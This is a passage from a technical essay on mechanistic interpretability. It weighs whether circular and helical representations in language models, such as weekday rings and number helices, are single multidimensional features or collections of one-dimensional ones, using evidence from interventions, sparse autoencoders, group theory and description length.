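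The two larger models make different mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are one day too early, which could result from a rotation that falls slightly short or from a count that misses a step. Llama gives 20 wrong answers, and 18 of them are either Tuesday or Thursday, which looks more like a preference for those words. Neither model can answer the same questions when they are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

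### Moving a day around the ring

The intervention changes the activation vector on the token for the starting day. Suppose the prompt starts from Tuesday and the researcher wants the model to calculate from Saturday instead:

1. Collect the activation vectors for this token from all the prompts, at one layer, and find their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map, called a circular probe, from those five numbers to the day's position on an ideal ring. This picks out a plane.
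3. Move the point in that plane to Saturday's position.
4. Replace everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts.
5. Let the model finish, and compare its scores for the two possible answers.

In symbols, the new activation vector is

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(α′) − P W x̄)

where x̄ is the average vector, W extracts the five components, P is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudo-inverse (which turns a position in the plane back into five components), and circle(α′) is the position of the target day. The published formula omits P W before the last x̄, so it subtracts a vector with thousands of entries from a pair of numbers.

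Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the vector with its average because the model might also store the day elsewhere, and "backup" circuits could then restore the original answer. The experiment therefore tests whether the plane is sufficient to set the starting day, but not whether the model needs it.

They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They reported the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the target answer, averaged over 294 weekday interventions. A negative number means the target now has the higher logit on average. Zero means the intervention did not steer the model at all, because step 4 removes the original day and a meaningless point in the plane gives neither answer a higher logit on average.

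Engels and colleagues concluded on their conference poster that the circle is causal. At layer 8 of Mistral, the weekday effect was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the target. In the early layers of both models, moving the point in the plane worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the target day, and usually better than replacing only the five components. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token.

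The probe was fitted to the task, so it might have found a plane that the original search would not. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the plane that they had found by clustering SAE elements at layer 8. They also tried both layer 8 planes at layer 6:

| Plane | Effect at layer 8 | Effect at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the task at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Found with the SAE at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

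The fitted plane worked slightly better than the SAE plane at the layer where it was fitted, but it was useless two layers earlier, where the SAE plane still worked. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. The comparison is good evidence that the SAE plane is more than a by-product of the task prompts. But because it only compares two planes, it doesn't show whether either can be split into one-dimensional features.

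In a further experiment, they placed the point at positions that no real day occupies. They tried 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the normal radius, and 100 angles, and recorded the model's top answer at each position. They concluded that the angle encodes the starting day at layer 5 of Mistral. The model therefore still treats a doubled Tuesday vector as Tuesday. Whether it also treats it as a stronger Tuesday is unclear, because a map of top answers does not show how confident the model was.

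### The missing control

A successful intervention on the plane does not rule out a smaller feature. If a single line in the plane were enough to steer the model, intervening on the whole plane would work too, because the plane contains the line. Engels and colleagues compared the plane only with larger replacements, the five components and the whole vector.

As a control, a researcher would choose a line through the centre of the ring, move the point to the target day's coordinate along that line, and set the other coordinate to its average. Repeating this for every angle would show whether any single line works as well as the plane. If the model uses only the angle, every line should fail, because points on the same side of the centre along a line all have the same angle. Each line could then produce at most two different answers for a given duration.

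The sweep over radius and angle partly provides this control, since its grid includes lines through the centre in many directions. If the top answer depends only on the angle, no line can produce all seven days. In this respect, the sweep is better evidence for a two-dimensional feature than the larger experiment, although it covers only one layer of one model.

Even if no single line is enough, the plane could still hold two features. A second control would change one coordinate and keep the other at its original value. If a plane held latitude and longitude as separate features, changing the latitude should affect answers about climate but leave answers about time zones mostly unchanged. For the weekday plane, a researcher would have to look for two axes whose coordinates each control a different part of the model's behaviour.

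The result of this control could depend on the question the model is given. On the idealised ring, Saturday and Sunday both have a coordinate of 0.90 along the axis that points midway between them, and no other day has more than 0.22. A model could therefore identify weekend days from that axis alone, even if it needs the whole plane to add days.

Steering also works without assuming planes or circles. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) repeated the calendar tasks on newer versions of Llama and Mistral and on Qwen 2.5 7B. To change January to February, they added the difference between the two months' average activation vectors. Applying this to the starting month shifted the answers in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, they had to change the last token instead, using averages for the predicted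 month. The differences between twelve averages can span up to eleven dimensions, so the result fits one ring and twelve separate directions equally well.

### Adding angles

A stronger argument for treating the plane as a unit comes from how a network could add days. If *a* is the angle of the starting day and *b* is the angle for the duration, the coordinates of the answer are

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

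sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and a duration of two days has an angle of 103 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine 0.97. The horizontal coordinate of the answer is

0.62 × (−0.22) − 0.78 × 0.97 ≈ −0.90

which is correct for Thursday. Sunday has the same horizontal coordinate as Tuesday, but two days after Sunday is Tuesday, at 0.62. No calculation that uses only the horizontal coordinate can give the right answer for both.

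However, this argument applies only to networks that add by rotating. On these axes, the vertical coordinate is different for every day, so a network could read that coordinate alone and look up the answer in a table. It would have to distinguish Tuesday at 0.78 from Wednesday at 0.97, which is possible but harder than distinguishing them in the plane. Researchers have to find out which method the network uses to establish that it needs both coordinates.

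In some small networks, they have done so. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small transformers trained only on modular addition, and found that they convert it into rotation about a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For each of several frequencies ω, the network computes both cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)). It then scores each possible answer *c* using another identity:

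cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

This score is highest when *c* is the correct answer. Both steps use the sine and the cosine together.

### A causal definition

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues spell out the task-based definition that they set aside. It starts with a set of prompts and a rule *h* that extracts the answer from the model's output. Let M be the part of the model after the layer being studied, and let P project an activation vector onto a subspace. The subspace is a representation space if

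h(M((I − P)xⱼ + P xₖ)) = h(M(xₖ))

for every pair of prompts *j* and *k*. In words, if we take the activation vector for one prompt and replace the part inside the subspace with the part from another prompt, the model must give the answer to the other prompt. The whole activation space always qualifies. A representation space is minimal if none with fewer dimensions exists, and a minimal one with more than one dimension is a multidimensional representation.

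Engels and colleagues call a representation space reducible if it divides into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, such that

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

Running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the outputs must give the same result as running it on both parts together.

Taken literally, this definition makes almost everything irreducible. Suppose the activation vectors for different starting days differ only inside the plane, and P₁ and P₂ are both representation spaces. If we combine Tuesday's P₁ part with Saturday's P₂ part, the model must answer as it would for Tuesday, because P₁ is a representation space, and also as it would for Saturday, because P₂ is one too. It cannot do both if the answers differ, so such a plane is reducible only if every prompt has the same answer. Even latitude and longitude would count as one feature in a task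 that uses both.

We could drop the requirement that each part be a representation space and keep only the equation, but then the definition becomes too lenient. If a model scores each possible answer *c* by cos(a + b − c), the score is

cos a cos(c − b) + sin a sin(c − b)

The first term depends only on the starting day's horizontal coordinate, and the second only on its vertical coordinate. For any fixed duration, the outputs for the two coordinates therefore add up to the output for the whole plane, and the same is true for any other pair of perpendicular axes. A model that adds days by rotating them would satisfy the equation, so its weekday ring would count as reducible.

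### Which lines survive a rotation?

The more useful idea in the appendix is a link to group theory, the mathematics of operations that we can combine and undo. The seven operations of moving forward by zero to six days form a group. A "representation" assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one operation after the other. The representation is irreducible if the origin is the only smaller subspace that every matrix maps to itself. To distinguish this sense from the statistical one, we can call the space that the matrices act on group-irreducible.

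On the weekday ring, moving forward by one day rotates the plane by about 51 degrees. A rotation maps a line through the origin to itself only if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, so this one maps no such line to itself, and the plane is group-irreducible. Moving forward by a day therefore mixes the two coordinates whatever axes an analyst chooses, as in the formulas for adding angles.

The result depends on using real numbers. Over the complex numbers, the plane splits into two one-dimensional parts. A point with coordinates x and y can be written as the pair x + iy and x − iy, and rotating the plane by an angle θ multiplies the first by e^(iθ) and the second by e^(−iθ), without mixing them. This split doesn't help an analyst much, because activations are real numbers. When x and y are real, the first complex number contains both of them and the second is its complex conjugate, so neither can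 change without the other.

The group criterion disagrees with the statistical tests about the square of four seasons. Moving forward by one season turns the square by 90 degrees, which maps no line to itself, so the plane is group-irreducible. Yet its separability index is zero. The operation for the next season is

(x, y) → (y, −x)

A network could carry out this operation with two separate yes-or-no features, one for long days and one for lengthening days, by copying one and reversing the other. It would not have to combine them as it combines a sine and a cosine, so the statistical result seems more informative here. If the network only had to move forward by half a year, the operation would be (x, y) → (−x, −y), which maps every line through the origin to itself, and the plane would split under both criteria.

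The criterion also cannot distinguish a ring from seven separate features. Suppose a network gives each day its own perpendicular direction, and moving forward by a day sends each direction to the next. This seven-dimensional space splits into one line, which holds the sum of all seven coordinates, and three planes, which rotate by about 51, 103 and 154 degrees with each day. The seven days form a ring in each plane, even though the network stores them as separate features.

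For networks trained only to carry out a group's operations, the criterion does identify parts that the networks use. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe an algorithm based on group representations that works for any finite group, and found that small networks consistently learn it. Some groups, such as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, have planes that do not split even over the complex numbers, so the algorithm cannot always use only one-dimensional parts. Training determines which of the parts available from the group a network uses, and the particular circuits and the order in which they developed varied arbitrarily from network to network.

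### Addition in base ten

A language model learns from much more than calendar arithmetic, so it might not use the group of seven days at all. It might count in ordinary numbers and convert the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* by a "generalised helix", which combines a straight line with circles of several periods:

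a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle with period 10 tracks a whole number's last digit. With period 2, the points track only whether the number is even or odd, and they lie on a line because the sine is always zero.

To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation vector with a fitted approximation of the right one. The table gives the largest increase in the correct answer's logit at any layer of GPT-J, one of the three models:

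| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation vector | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Line and circles | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix worked better than the principal components, which had the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector, which suggests that addition depends on them. But the principal components worked better for multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so the subspace that best explains one task can miss something that matters for another.

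Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the circles. They found the helix for a + b on the last token, but could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, so the models' use of the cosine formula remains a hypothesis.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the same machinery for calendar questions. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Their evidence comes from several kinds of intervention:

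- **Locating the sum.** They trained subspaces so that swapping their contents between prompts would change the answer in a predictable way. Before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could change the starting month and the duration separately on the last token. Afterwards they could change only the answer.
- **Moving sums between tasks.** When they copied the contents of such subspaces from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, copying from the August question into an addition prompt made the model answer 14 or, sometimes, 114. The copied state also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September.
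- **Steering with number circles.** Probes for circles fitted only to addition could steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to multiply the size of the change by ten, however, which suggests that these circles do not fully control the answer.

Feucht and colleagues did find calendar rings in this model, on the token for the starting day or month at many layers. But on the last token, where the model computes the sum, they could not reliably find a ring until layers 22 to 25, several layers too late for the addition. Engels and colleagues had found a clear ring for the predicted weekday at layer 25 of Mistral, and suggested that the model might have computed the weekday by trigonometry. If Mistral works like Llama 3.1, that ring stores the answer and played no part in the addition.

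The errors also suggest that Llama 3.1 does not rotate the calendar ring. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 per cent when the sum ran into the next year. A rotation has no first month, so crossing from December to January should not make it less accurate. In 63 per cent of interventions on month questions that the model had answered wrongly, copying the state into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

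These findings are compatible with the original interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the day on its own token in the early layers, before the addition. The model can read the starting day from the plane even if it then translates the day into a number. But the findings cast doubt on their stronger claim that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. If the model only has to identify the day, it could do so with seven separate directions, and the argument based on adding angles no longer applies to the weekday plane. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they warn that others may work differently. They also did not test counting backwards or finding the distance between two dates.

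Their analysis of individual neurons shows another case where causal use and statistics disagree. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that do most of the addition. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form separate clusters, one for each period. Each cluster computes the sum on its own circle, and the clusters write to perpendicular directions.

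A number's position on the circle with period 100 determines its position on the circle with period 10, but the network computes the two separately. A statistical test would not split them, because they share a lot of information. Within most of the circles, by contrast, several neurons combine to produce one angle. Causal evidence therefore supports treating the number representation as several features, most of them two-dimensional, even though they are far from independent.

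### Comparing two positions

Rotation can require several dimensions even when a quantity does not repeat. The character count that Gurnee and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku runs from 1 to 150 without repeating. A probe along a single line predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activation vectors for the 150 counts follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation.

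The model uses this subspace to predict when to start a new line. Removing it made the model much worse at this but had little effect on its other predictions. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

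The researchers also explain why one dimension would not be enough. To detect the end of a line, an attention head compares the character count with the line width by taking the dot product of two vectors. If each quantity were a single number, the dot product would just multiply them. A count of 40 would then score 1,600 in a line of 40 characters and 4,000 in a line of 100, although only the first line is full. In a plane, the head can compare angles instead. If *p* is the angle for the count and *q* the angle for the width, the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is

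cos p cos q + sin p sin q = cos(p − q)

If the character count and the line width are each represented as a point on a circle, the dot product an attention head computes between the two vectors is highest when their angles match. The head can move this peak to a few characters before the end of the line by first rotating one of the vectors. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. The directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the heads transform them. Inside one head, the similarity reaches almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width.

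Whether a multidimensional subspace is one unit can depend on which part of the network we examine. For example, several attention heads together build a curve in a plane that represents the number of characters remaining in a line of text. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, and distinguishing 5 remaining characters from 17 requires the sum of the heads' outputs. Each head therefore contributes a nearly one-dimensional piece, but later layers can read the exact number only from the sum.

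A network can also use two quantities together even though they are separate features. To decide whether the next word fits on the line, the model has to compare the word's length with the number of characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents these quantities in perpendicular subspaces, and that a flat boundary through the combined space separates words that fit from words that don't. The decision depends on both quantities, but each has its own meaning, and a researcher can change either one without changing the other.

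## Could the same subspace be described as many one-dimensional features?

Every point in a plane lies along some direction in that plane, so we can always describe the plane using single directions. Anthropic's Chris Olah accepted in 2024 that any multidimensional feature can probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones. But the collection may not describe the network as well as the plane does, depending on whether the network represents values between the named points, how many directions an accurate reconstruction needs, and how we measure the length of a description.

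### A ring as a collection of rays

Each ray from the origin through a point on a ring has a fixed meaning, so Olah treats it as essentially a one-dimensional feature. A smooth ring is then an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. This explains why methods built for single directions still work on rings. A probe that detects Tuesday, or a steering vector that adds Tuesday, only needs Tuesday's ray, so it can work whether or not that ray is part of a multidimensional feature.

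Olah suggests two considerations for choosing between the descriptions. One is continuity. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, treating the ring as one multidimensional feature is more natural. The other is whether the ring has a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describes it particularly naturally.

On a smooth, evenly filled ring, no set of directions is special, because turning them all by 10 degrees gives an equally good set. On the weekday heptagon, the original seven directions fit exactly, but the same turn leaves every day at a distance of 0.17 from the nearest direction. These considerations can conflict when a network usually represents the seven named days but sometimes represents times between them. Continuity then supports treating the plane as one feature, but the concentration of the data around the named days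 supports describing it with seven directions.

### "Very late on Monday"

Engels and colleagues tested continuity in Mistral 7B. They put "very early on" or "very late on" before each weekday and plotted the layer 30 activations on the first two principal components of the plain weekdays' activations. The "very early" vectors lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" vectors lay closer to the next day. They report similar results for "morning" and "evening", although their text and captions are inconsistent about which plot shows which phrases.

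The seven points moved around the ring, so the effect of "very late" depended on the day. This rules out one simple explanation, that lateness is a separate feature whose direction the model adds to the day's vector, because adding the same direction would shift all seven points the same way across the plane.

The result is evidence against seven one-dimensional features that never occur together, but it doesn't rule out seven graded features that can be active together. Suppose "very late on Monday" activates a Monday direction at 0.8 and a Tuesday direction at 0.3. On the idealised ring, the sum is (0.99, 0.23), which lies 13 degrees from Monday at a distance of 1.01 from the centre. This is almost exactly where "very late on Monday" would lie on a continuous ring.

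The choice of layer also limits the result. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so layer 30 is close to the output, where activation vectors may largely reflect the model's next-word prediction. "Very late on Monday" could make "Tuesday" more likely as the next word even if the model does not represent a time between the two days. The researchers did not test whether later layers use the intermediate positions, and their sweep over angles at layer 5 couldn't show this because it recorded only which weekday the model output.

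Engels and colleagues do not include continuity in their definition of irreducibility. They expected continuity to lower the mixture index and strengthen their "subjective perception" of the circle as a feature that represents time.

Bhalla and colleagues tested intermediate values in Llama 3.1 8B by gradually moving activation vectors from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. This is weak evidence of continuity, because if the logit for one word falls steadily while the logit for another rises, their probabilities follow a smooth curve even if the two directions are unrelated.

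A more informative test would be to move in a straight line from Monday to Wednesday and check whether Tuesday becomes the most likely answer on the way. On the idealised ring, the halfway point is (0.39, 0.49), which lies in Tuesday's direction. If the seven days had perpendicular directions, the halfway point would have no component in Tuesday's direction. Passing this test would show that the model uses the arrangement of the days, but seven one-dimensional features arranged in a plane would pass too.

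### How an SAE covers a circle

Engels and colleagues also trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with two dictionary elements had to use both on every point. Because the coefficients can't be negative, two directions can only produce points in the wedge between them. The SAE rebuilt the circle inside that wedge, away from the origin, and used a constant offset to shift it back.

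An SAE with ten elements had almost no offset. Its elements spread out around the circle, and only some were active on each point. Bhalla and colleagues note that no choice of directions was natural, so two training runs can produce different elements for the same circle. They suggest that this may partly explain why the elements of real SAEs vary between runs.

The sparsity penalty also makes the two-element solution less favorable in a language model than on an isolated circle. The offset is the same for every input, so both elements would have to stay active to cancel it, even on text that mentions no weekday.

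### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a feature manifold:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of elements reconstructs every point on the manifold. The group has no more elements than the manifold's span dimension, so a ring needs two.
- **Tiling.** Each element responds to one region of the manifold. In the extreme case, which they call shattering, elements for different regions are almost never active together.
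- **Dilution.** This is a form of tiling in which many overlapping elements are active at once and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

A theorem guarantees that an idealised decoder achieves capture if the dictionary contains a group of elements that spans the right subspace, the reconstruction error is small enough, and no two elements in the dictionary are too similar. For a plane, the cosine similarity between elements must be below 1/3, so they must be at least 71 degrees apart. If ten elements are spaced evenly around a ring, neighbouring elements are only 36 degrees apart, so the theorem doesn't guarantee capture.

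To test trained SAEs, the researchers created 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and made each data point by adding together points from several of them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when they could use about four elements per data point. With fewer, they broke the manifolds into fragments, and with more, redundant elements diluted the representation.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. None represented the manifolds compactly. Reconstructions of a manifold kept getting more accurate as more elements were allowed, even when the number of elements was well above the manifold's span dimension. On the manifold for years, some elements responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For weekdays, the shape of each element's region depended partly on the SAE's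 design. The kind that keeps a fixed number of the strongest elements divided the space by angle, while those that penalize the sum of the coefficients divided it with straight boundaries.

Tiling also makes it harder to find all the elements that belong to one manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took three elements each for colours, weekdays and temperature, then compared five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity between the elements' directions did not separate the three groups, but two measures based on when elements were active did. The test used only nine elements, but the result fits Engels and colleagues' suggestion to combine directional similarity with a measure of how often elements are active together.

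### How many directions does a subspace need?

The number of directions needed to cover a feature can be very large. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a lower bound on it. Suppose a feature spans *d* dimensions, and consider only its values of length *t*. We want a dictionary that can rebuild each of them to within an error ε, using at most *k* directions at a time. If *k* is smaller than *d*, the number of directions in the dictionary must be at least

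C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C is a constant that depends on *d*, *k* and the range of directions that the feature covers. If *k* is at least *d*, then *d* directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

For a smooth ring of radius 1 with one direction active at a time, we can calculate exactly how many directions an SAE needs. If the error can be at most 0.1, each direction covers points within 5.7 degrees of it, so the SAE needs 32 directions. It would need only 16 if coefficients could be negative, because each line would then cover opposite sides of the ring. If the error can be at most 0.01, the SAE needs 315 directions. Reducing the error tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many directions, which matches the bound's exponent of 1 when *d* is 2 and *k* is 1.

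The number grows much faster in higher dimensions. For a six-dimensional feature, reducing the permitted error tenfold has the following effect on the bound:

| Directions active at once | Exponent | Increase in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100,000 times |
| 2 | 2 | 100 times |
| 3 | 1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | – | None: six directions are enough |

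These figures compare one bound at two levels of error. They don't give the actual number of directions, because Dalili and Mahdavi don't specify the value of C.

The bound also relies on an assumption called local richness. The feature's subspace must contain a patch made up of every direction within some angle of a central one, and each of those directions must be a possible value of the feature. A smooth ring satisfies this because any arc of the ring is such a patch. The seven weekdays do not because they are isolated points, and seven directions reconstruct them perfectly with one active at a time. Whether the many-direction description is inefficient therefore depends on whether the feature is continuous.

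Even a continuous feature can fail the assumption. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. A curve is one-dimensional, so it can't fill a patch of directions in a six-dimensional space. The number of single directions needed to cover a smooth curve is roughly proportional to its length divided by ε, however many dimensions it spans. The steep growth in the table applies to features that fill their subspaces, but many of the manifolds that researchers have found are curves.

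Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the penalty many SAEs place on the sum of their coefficients can favour more directions than are needed to span a feature's subspace. Suppose the feature's values are spread evenly over a circle or sphere, and the dictionary already contains perpendicular directions that span the subspace. If the penalty is not too strong, adding any other direction in the subspace lowers the average loss. For example, take a point midway between two perpendicular directions on a circle of radius 1, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of coefficient. The best reconstruction from the two directions has a loss of 0.131, but adding a direction that points straight at the point reduces the loss to 0.095. The proof assumes the best possible coefficients for each input and does not cover SAEs that limit the number of active elements instead.

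### Replacing directions with subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), selects groups of directions, much as block-sparse featurizers do. It keeps the groups whose coordinate vectors are longest, and a penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within each group.

For GPT-2-small, they trained a SASA with 4,096 groups of six directions and allowed 20 groups to be active at once. They compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions and active coordinates. The table shows SASA's results alongside the best of the three SAEs on each measure:

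| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption for concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for automatically written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first row measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token after the reconstructed vectors replace the originals. SASA lost 1.3 per cent of the performance, three to four times as much as the SAEs, which lost 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Absorption occurs when the main elements for a concept fail to respond and other elements represent it instead. The third row tests whether the units that detect a family, such as weekdays, also identify which member is present.

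Both of SASA's advantages depend partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. When they measured absorption for families, they scored each SASA group as a unit but scored SAE elements separately. For the third row, they used one group of six directions or up to six SAE elements, which is a fairer match in size. However, they chose the SAE elements for how well they detect the family, and other elements might distinguish its members better.

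In Mistral 7B, one SASA group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the activation vector's component in that group's subspace, the total probability the model assigned to month names in suitable prompts fell from 86 to 41 per cent. Removing a random subspace had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the group contains information the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model uses the group's coordinates together.

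A group can also contain more than one concept. A six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. It might be one feature for time, or four features that share a group because training favored grouping them. It is still unclear after training how many features a group contains, as with the block-sparse featurizers that Jerpelea and Ananthram tested.

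### Which description is shorter?

We can also compare descriptions by their length. Suppose we want to send someone GPT-2-small's activation vectors for weekdays. We send a dictionary once, then a short code for each input. The calculations here are our own and use round numbers.

If each number in the dictionary takes 16 bits, one direction in the 768-dimensional space takes 12,288 bits, and seven directions take 86,016. A plane takes only 24,800 bits, for two directions and the seven days' coordinates in the plane. With either dictionary, specifying one of seven equally likely days takes another 2.8 bits per input. The description that uses the plane is therefore about 61,000 bits shorter, however many inputs we send.

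For a smooth ring, the difference in bits grows with the accuracy required. At an error of 0.1, the 32 directions take about 393,000 bits, and at 0.01, the 315 directions take about 3.9 million. The two directions that define the plane take 24,576 bits in both cases. Specifying a position on the ring takes as many bits as specifying one of the 32 or 315 directions.

The result can change if we use a less efficient code. Suppose the weekdays are part of a dictionary with 24,576 elements, whose names all have the same length. Each name then takes 14.6 bits. Suppose also that each coefficient takes 8 bits.

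| Code for each input | Seven directions | Plane | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-length names, plane stored as two separate elements | 22.6 bits | 45.2 bits | Seven directions, after about 2,700 inputs |
| Same-length names, plane named once with two coordinates | 22.6 bits | 30.6 bits | Seven directions, after about 7,700 inputs |
| Shorter names for commoner elements, plane named once with a day and a strength | Same as plane | Same as directions | Plane, for any number of inputs |

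The first row assumes axes that no day lies on, so every day needs both coordinates. An SAE's training resembles this row because it penalizes each active coefficient but not the size of the dictionary. Over hundreds of millions of training tokens, using fewer coefficients per input saves far more than storing five extra directions adds. In the last row, a direction for Monday has a longer name than the whole weekday plane because it is active only a seventh as often. The extra length equals the 2.8 bits that the plane's code needs to specify the day.

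The most efficient code describes the seven directions by their positions in a shared plane, but this does not make the plane one feature. The saving justifies mentioning the shared plane, whether we count one feature or seven. On a smooth ring, no short list of positions is enough, so even the shortest description needs a variable for position. Efficient description therefore supports a multidimensional feature most strongly when the feature is continuous.

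### The arrangement needs an explanation

The interpretability researcher Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that a list of feature directions is an incomplete explanation even if each direction is described perfectly. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a model's activation vectors perfectly, and we can say in plain language when each of its features is active. We could then use those descriptions to build a copy of the activation space, giving each feature an arbitrary direction nearly perpendicular to the others. The same features would be active on the same inputs, but the weekdays would no longer be in order around a ring. Mendel argues that a network could do less with the copy, so the descriptions must have missed some of the structure in the original space.

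We could send the directions, but Mendel objects that a huge table of numbers is no more an explanation than the network's own weights. A table of the cosine similarities between elements fixes their arrangement except for rotation or reflection, but it has the same problem, because a dictionary of 24,576 elements has about 302 million pairs. For the seven weekdays, a rule can replace the table of 21 pairs. The angle between two days is about 51 degrees times the number of steps between them, and their similarity is the cosine of that angle.

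This argument is a good reason to add the ring to the description, but a weaker reason to replace seven features with one. In Prieto and colleagues' word-compression network, word statistics explain the ring of months, and the many-feature description is still correct. Mendel himself leaves open whether researchers will explain such arrangements case by case, add a theory of arrangement to superposition, or replace superposition.

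### Animals and their attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, questions the assumption that one list of features must both add up to the activation vector and match what the network uses. He imagines a model with directions for a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace. Fifty other directions in the same subspace represent attributes such as size and furriness, and every animal is a combination of these attributes. One circuit reads the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Another reads the furriness direction to predict whether an animal might be a problem for someone with allergies.

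Either set of directions can reconstruct the activation vector, but adding the two reconstructions gives a vector twice as long as the original. Halving all the coefficients fixes the length, but then they no longer match what the circuits read. In a diagram based on this combined dictionary, the elephant circuit would get half of its input from the elephant feature and the rest from fifty attributes. Using only one set makes some circuits simple and others complicated. A circuit that reads size would need up to a thousand connections if we used only the animal directions, and the elephant circuit would need fifty if we used only the attribute directions.

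One objection is that the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. The model couldn't give an elephant an arbitrary set of attributes, because changing the attributes would change the animal. Bushnaq replies that the circuits that read the elephant direction still exist, and that a description using only attributes makes them hard to recognise. His example is hypothetical, and he only guesses that real models often work this way. He suggests identifying circuits first and then finding the features from the directions they read and write.

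The weekday plane could work the same way. A circuit that recalls facts about Tuesdays might read only the Tuesday direction, while another that compares times of the week might need both coordinates. The plane would then count as seven one-dimensional features for the first circuit and one two-dimensional feature for the second.

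## Do the tests identify real entities or record the analyst's choices?

If the number of features in the weekday plane depends on which circuit we examine or how we set up a test, then the word "irreducible" might describe our procedure more than the network. That would be awkward for researchers who look for features to learn what a network contains.

### The search for ground-truth variables

Engels and colleagues take a realist view. They write that the field's ultimate aim is to turn the circuits of future models into programs that we can formally verify, and that this requires finding the "ground truth" variables of language models. They see their rings as a step towards those variables. But they concede that their two indices give a possibly subjective degree of reducibility. A degree is hard to convert into a list of variables, because a program either has a given variable or doesn't.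 If a plane has a separability index of 0.37 bits, for example, we still don't know whether to write one variable or two.

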